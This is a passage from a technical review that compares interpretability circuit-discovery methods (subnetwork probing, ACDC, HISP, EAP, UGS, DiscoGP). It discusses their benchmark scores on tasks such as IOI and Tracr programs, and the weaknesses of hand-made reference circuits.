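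Mask learning also makes it easier to optimise the values that replace ablated outputs. Li and Janson wanted to replace each ablated component's output with the constant that harms performance least. The best constants depend on which edges remain, so ACDC would have to optimise them again for every candidate circuit, whereas UGS and HCGS can train them alongside the mask.

Trained constants might instead teach the model the task, much as a classifier can. To check this, Li and Janson also trained constants for random IOI circuits of 400 to 500 edges. These circuits had an average divergence of 2.72, compared with 0.18 for a UGS circuit, so the constants alone weren't enough to teach the task. The constants were trained only briefly in this test, but in a smaller check, further training didn't tend to help the random circuits.

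### Scores in the 2025 benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, used UGS to represent mask learning. They measured how much of the full model's performance a circuit C recovers:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

where m is a logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the model scores 1. They calculated f for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the edges, then summarised the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so it rewards circuits that outperform the model.

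They also reported AUC on a small transformer trained to contain a known IOI circuit. The table includes two versions of EAP-IG, which improves on EAP by averaging gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs or activations. NAP-IG is a similar method that scores nodes, which here are individual dimensions of a component's output.

| Method | CMD, IOI, GPT-2 small | CMD, IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | AUC, known circuit |
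|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| NAP-IG (nodes) | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

UGS is among the best methods on IOI but clearly worse than the edge attribution methods on multiple choice. Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with inputs performs best on average and that UGS remains competitive. The node-level method does much worse than the edge-level ones on IOI, probably because including a node adds many edges at once.

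On CPR, UGS scored 0.97 and 0.98 for IOI on GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5, against 1.85 and 1.63 for EAP-IG with inputs. The lower scores aren't really a failure, because UGS trains its masks to match the model, and a perfect match at every circuit size would score exactly 1.

CMD may also understate the benefits of mask learning. It weights each percentage point of circuit size equally, so circuits with at most 5% of the edges account for only about a twentieth of the range. People can hope to study circuits this small, and UGS did well on them in Li and Janson's experiments.

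UGS has no scores for the two larger models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, because it ran out of memory on an 80 GB processor even with one example at a time. The benchmark's results table has no entry for ACDC or node-level SP, so it can't be used to compare either with UGS.

The rankings have also changed. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that teams notably improved results on the benchmark's circuit task by combining methods and adding regularisation.

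### Learned masks in 2026

*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) applied learned masks to two speech models, HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0. It used DiscoGP, a method developed for text models that masks weights and edges together. The loss rewards a small circuit that performs the task and poor performance from the rest of the model.

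DiscoGP shares SP's general technique, but Wei and colleagues don't present it as a version of SP. It uses a Gumbel-sigmoid mask, which amounts to the hard concrete formula without the stretching and clipping. Its experiment still looks a lot like the 2021 probe, since both train a mask and a classification head on a frozen model.

For comparison, Wei and colleagues also trained a head on the unmasked model. The test accuracies for Wav2Vec 2.0 on three tasks were:

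| Task | Trained head, no mask | Mask, pre-trained model | Mask, random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels | 55.3% | 85.6% | 74.3% |
| Consonants | 48.1% | 81.2% | 57.6% |
| Keywords | 89.8% | 94.1% | 78.1% |

The masks on the pre-trained model kept under 4% of its weights and under 2% of its edges. Replacing the trained head with a fixed random one made almost no difference, so the head isn't responsible for the high scores.

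Wei and colleagues take the gap between the pre-trained and random models as evidence that the circuits reflect what the model learned in pre-training. That seems right, but training the mask must also have taught the network a good deal of the task, because on vowels and consonants a mask over random weights did better than a trained head on the intact pre-trained model. They suggest that the mask's extra parameters may act somewhat like fine-tuning.

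Memory was again a problem because DiscoGP's edge search for HuBERT didn't fit on a 24 GB processor, so Wei and colleagues tried leaving some connections out of the search. For vowels on HuBERT, a moderate cut lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 84.5%, and the most aggressive cut lowered it to 42.2%.

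## How subnetwork probing compared with ACDC

Conmy and colleagues compared adapted SP with ACDC and HISP on five tasks that already had a reference circuit. Researchers had worked out three of these circuits by hand in trained language models. The other two came from Tracr, a compiler that writes a known algorithm into a transformer's weights.

| Task | Model | What the model does | Edges in the reference circuit |
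|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Names the person who receives something | 1,041 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | Completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year | 262 |
| Docstring | 4-layer attention-only model | Predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation | 37 |
| tracr-xproportion | Compiled | Gives the share of "x" items so far at each position in a list | 10 |
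| tracr-reverse | Compiled | Reverses a list | 15 |

Michel, Levy and Neubig proposed HISP in 2019 for pruning attention heads. Conmy and colleagues extended it to other components and to corrupted inputs. It gives a component C the score

I(C) = average over prompts of |(C(x) − C(x′)) · ∂F/∂C(x)|,

where x is the original prompt, x′ is the corrupted one and F is the metric. This estimates how much F would change if C(x′) replaced C(x). HISP then keeps the k highest-scoring components. As with SP, the comparison counts every edge between two kept nodes.

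### The edge-level scores

The table shows edge-level AUC for corrupted-input ablation and zero ablation. The Tracr models don't output probabilities over words, so they have no KL results.

| Metric | Task | ACDC, corrupted | SP, corrupted | HISP, corrupted | ACDC, zero | SP, zero | HISP, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 |
| KL | Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
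| KL | IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Task | Docstring | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 | 0.929 | 0.482 | 0.821 |
| Task | Greater-Than | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 | 0.491 | 0.639 | 0.706 |
| Task | IOI | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 |
| Task | tracr-xproportion | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Task | tracr-reverse | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

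With KL divergence and corrupted inputs, ACDC beats SP by 0.045 to 0.047 on all three language tasks. The paper gives one figure per setting and no error bars, so the lead's consistency across tasks is stronger evidence than its size.

ACDC's lead disappears when the methods optimise each task's own metric, such as the logit difference for IOI. SP then clearly beats ACDC on Greater-Than and IOI. ACDC's Greater-Than score nearly halves with the change of metric, while SP's hardly changes.

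Some of the recovered IOI circuits had logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. This over-optimisation is a good reason to prefer KL divergence, but ACDC's advantage over SP then depends on using it.

SP performs much worse with zero ablation. With KL divergence, its scores fall to between 0.163 and 0.486, even though the 2021 probe worked by setting weights to zero. The original work on the three language circuits used other kinds of ablation, so the correct circuits may differ under zero ablation, but that doesn't explain why SP's scores drop so much more than ACDC's.

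HISP's figures deserve less weight. They are identical under both ablations in seven of the eight rows, even though the ablation changes the formula. It's also unclear what HISP's KL scores measure. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been removed, so its gradient there is zero. They avoided KL divergence in EAP for this reason, but HISP uses the same gradient.

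### Scoring nodes instead of edges

Edge-level scoring puts SP at a disadvantage because SP can't remove an edge between two nodes that it keeps. Conmy and colleagues therefore also scored how well each method identified the right nodes. With corrupted inputs, the results were:

| Metric | Task | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Docstring | 0.950 | 0.928 | 0.881 |
| KL | Greater-Than | 0.890 | 0.827 | 0.642 |
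| KL | IOI | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.668 |
| Task | Docstring | 0.938 | 0.941 | 0.889 |
| Task | Greater-Than | 0.766 | 0.811 | 0.631 |
| Task | IOI | 0.777 | 0.797 | 0.728 |
| Task | tracr-xproportion | 0.750 | 0.818 | 0.909 |
| Task | tracr-reverse | 0.312 | 0.375 | 0.750 |

With KL divergence, ACDC still leads on every language task. Its lead shrinks on Docstring and IOI but grows on Greater-Than, so the way SP's edges are counted can't fully explain that lead. With task metrics, SP beats ACDC on all five tasks, though only by 0.003 on Docstring.

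### The Tracr results

In the main text, Conmy and colleagues write that ACDC has a higher AUC than both other methods on IOI, Greater-Than and tracr-reverse, and call it the best algorithm overall partly for that reason. But in their table, ACDC scores only 0.200 on tracr-reverse with corrupted inputs, barely above SP's 0.193 and far below HISP's 0.577. The claim about tracr-reverse is true only with zero ablation, where ACDC scores a perfect 1.000.

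An AUC of 0.2 doesn't necessarily mean that a method ranks edges backwards, even though it looks worse than guessing. If a search returns at most a fifth of the reference edges until it returns the whole graph, the pessimistic curve stays at 0.2 almost all the way across, and the area under it is about 0.2.

Miller and colleagues traced the low scores to the reference circuits. In tracr-xproportion, one reference edge carries only each item's position in the list. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit needs the edge. A corrupted list has the same positions, so replacing the edge's value with its value on that list changes nothing, and a search that uses corrupted inputs correctly removes the edge.

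When Miller and colleagues used reference circuits that matched the ablation, ACDC and edge-level versions of SP and HISP all recovered both circuits perfectly. Conmy and colleagues had tried to avoid the problem by randomising the position information in their corrupted inputs, so it isn't clear why their scores were still so low. Either way, the Tracr results with corrupted inputs are weak evidence about which method is better.

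The zero-ablation results are more useful. SP scored 1.000 on both Tracr tasks at node level but 0.829 and 0.801 at edge level. It ranked the nodes perfectly, and its edge-level scores were lower only because the comparison added every edge between those nodes.

### Tests without a reference circuit

Conmy and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on a previously identified circuit. They used induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" when "A" appears again. For each circuit, they measured the KL divergence from the full model and counted the edges. A better method reaches a lower divergence with fewer edges.

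The model was a two-layer attention-only transformer with 305 edges, and the data were 40 passages of 300 tokens. ACDC did slightly better than SP and HISP with both kinds of ablation. With zero ablation, for example, ACDC produced all the best trade-offs above 20 edges. Its results also depended partly on tuning, because Conmy and colleagues found that testing the heads in increasing numerical order was important for good results here.

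#### Shuffled weights

They then repeated the test on a reset network, as Cao and colleagues had done with BERT. They reset it by shuffling the weights within each layer, which destroys the behaviour but preserves features such as the typical size of activations. They used each method to search the shuffled network for a subgraph that matched the original model's predictions.

All three methods reached a much lower divergence on the trained network than on the shuffled one, so they were all detecting some real structure. But HISP and SP with zero ablation also lowered the divergence on the shuffled network, and SP with corrupted inputs did so to some extent. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

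This is a fair warning, but SP could lower the divergence without building an induction circuit out of shuffled weights. Removing a scrambled head may stop it from distorting the output, which would bring the predictions closer to the original model's.

A more recent objection is that a learned mask can score well by making errors cancel. Suppose a model favours the right name by 3.0 logits. Removing head A raises this to 5.0, removing head B lowers it to 1.0, and removing both leaves it at 3.0. ACDC tests each head's edges separately and keeps them because each removal changes the output a lot. A learned mask can switch off both heads, which leaves the output unchanged and lowers the penalty. The resulting circuit is smaller and just as accurate, but it leaves out two heads that the model uses.

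One remedy is to train the mask while removing random or deliberately damaging combinations of components outside the circuit, instead of always removing all of them. If A is restored while B stays removed, the errors no longer cancel. The random sampling in SP has a little of this effect early in training, but the effect fades as mask values settle at 0 or 1.

Success on a random network shows that a method can find a spurious circuit, but not that the circuits it finds in trained networks are spurious. The relevant measure is the gap between the method's results on the trained and random networks, and SP does show a gap.

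#### OR gates

All three methods fail on the toy transformer with an OR gate. Its MLP computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, and x and y are the outputs of two heads. Both heads output 1 on the test prompt, so the result is 1.

ACDC and SP each keep one of the two inputs, but HISP misses both. When both heads are active, the ReLU receives −1, where its slope is zero, so neither head appears to matter.

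### Why hand-made reference circuits are imperfect

The AUC scores treat the reference circuits as correct, but these circuits don't fully reproduce their models' behaviour. The IOI reference circuit has a logit difference of 3.24, compared with the model's 4.11, and its KL divergence from the model is 0.44.

The Docstring reference is worse, scoring the right answer 1.6 logits below the wrong ones on average, whereas the full model scores it 0.48 above. The researchers who found the circuit proposed its edges but couldn't test them, because they lacked software for editing individual edges. One ACDC circuit had 98 edges to the reference's 37, but a much lower KL divergence (0.67 versus 1.1). A method that found this more faithful circuit would be penalized for the extra edges.

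Some reference edges also depend on judgement calls. The published Greater-Than circuit includes connections from all earlier layers into certain attention heads. These would have made up more than half of the reference edges, so Conmy and colleagues kept only the ones from MLPs.

A reference circuit can also include components that the search objective gives little reason to keep. The IOI circuit contains negative name movers, which are heads that push the output away from the right answer. ACDC never found them when it maximised the logit difference. With KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds, along with many heads outside the reference circuit.

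A task may have more than one correct circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using inputs with rarer or more common words. The circuits had different edges but worked almost interchangeably. If that is typical, a low AUC may mean that a method found a different circuit that works equally well. A lead of 0.05 over SP is small compared with all this uncertainty.

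### InterpBench: circuits fixed by training

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem by training transformers to contain known circuits. They started with Tracr programs for tasks such as removing repeated items or detecting spam keywords, and assigned each program step to a component of a new transformer.

During training, they copied component activations from one input into a run on another. The output had to change as the program's output would if the component had an assigned step, and stay correct if it had none. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary trained network than Tracr's do.

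They ran five methods on 16 of these models and compared edge-level AUCs. The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen score from the first method is higher than one from the second, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC vs node-level SP | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| ACDC vs edge-level SP | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| ACDC vs EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| ACDC vs EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |
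| Edge-level SP vs EAP-IG | 0.308 | 0.486 |

This is much clearer evidence against node-level SP than the 2023 results. Edge-level SP comes far closer to ACDC. The difference between the two is statistically significant, but the effect size is below 0.56, the minimum that Gupta and colleagues call small.

A significant result with such a tiny effect looks odd. Gupta and colleagues name a test that treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, but with 16 scores each and an effect size of 0.541, that test would give a p-value of around 0.7. The reported values better fit a paired test, which compares the methods model by model. If the test was paired, ACDC beat edge-level SP fairly consistently, but by small margins.

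Gupta and colleagues suggest that SP and EAP struggled because they rely on gradients, which were very small in these models. Training had continued until the models passed every check, which may be why the gradients were so small. But small gradients can't fully explain the results. Edge-level SP and EAP-IG also rely on gradients, yet edge-level SP did significantly better than node-level SP, and EAP-IG roughly matched ACDC. Node-level SP more likely did poorly because node masks include extra edges.

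The models are also tiny, and each performs a single algorithm, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same components. Gupta and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to larger models. The circuits are also open to some doubt, because zero-ablating components outside them sometimes changed the output considerably.

### Later comparisons

Some later papers relied on the 2023 result without testing SP again. Syed and colleagues cite ACDC's win over SP and HISP, then conclude that EAP outperforms all previous methods. Their experiments compare EAP with ACDC on three tasks and don't include SP. EAP beat ACDC on two of them, so it would probably have beaten SP on those too. On the third, ACDC with KL divergence beat EAP, so the result doesn't show how EAP compares with SP.

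*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reran SP in 2026 on 16 small models, 15 of them from InterpBench. It removed models with duplicate circuits and averaged results over five random seeds. In the table, precision is the median share of kept edges that are correct when circuits are limited to the size of the reference circuit. As in the 2025 benchmark, a lower CMD means the circuit behaves more like the full model.

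| Method | Median AUC, all thresholds | Precision | Mean CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.043 |
| Edge-level SP | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.047 |
| Node-level SP | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.138 |

Edge-level SP preserves behaviour almost as well as ACDC but is clearly worse at finding the known edges. This makes sense because SP's loss rewards any small subgraph that behaves like the model, whether or not it's the one that training produced. Which method is better therefore depends partly on whether the goal is to reproduce a behaviour or to locate the mechanism behind it.

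The size of ACDC's lead in AUC also depends on how the curve is drawn. When the 2026 paper scored circuits at ten fixed sizes instead of at every threshold, ACDC's median fell slightly below GCL's 0.946, and edge-level SP performed about as well as GCL.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* is more favourable to learned masks. It concludes that methods which optimise all edges together tend to beat heuristic searches such as ACDC, and names DiscoGP as the best reported method. Results for Edge Pruning and UGS on GPT-2 small agree with this. But both are newer edge-level methods, so the conclusion doesn't overturn ACDC's lead over the 2023 version of SP.

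### Running times

None of these comparisons includes a measured running time for SP. Conmy and colleagues timed only ACDC, as did Miller and colleagues, whose faster implementation shows how much running time depends on the code. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* describes SP's computation only as a sum over training steps, which have to run one after another.

Based on a rough count, which method is faster seems to depend on the size of the model. Gupta and colleagues trained SP for 3,000 epochs on graphs that typically have a few hundred edges. ACDC needs about one pass through the data per edge, so it probably did less work on these models. GPT-2 small's graph is much larger, so 3,000 epochs of SP would take far fewer passes than ACDC, although each SP pass takes more compute because it also calculates gradients.
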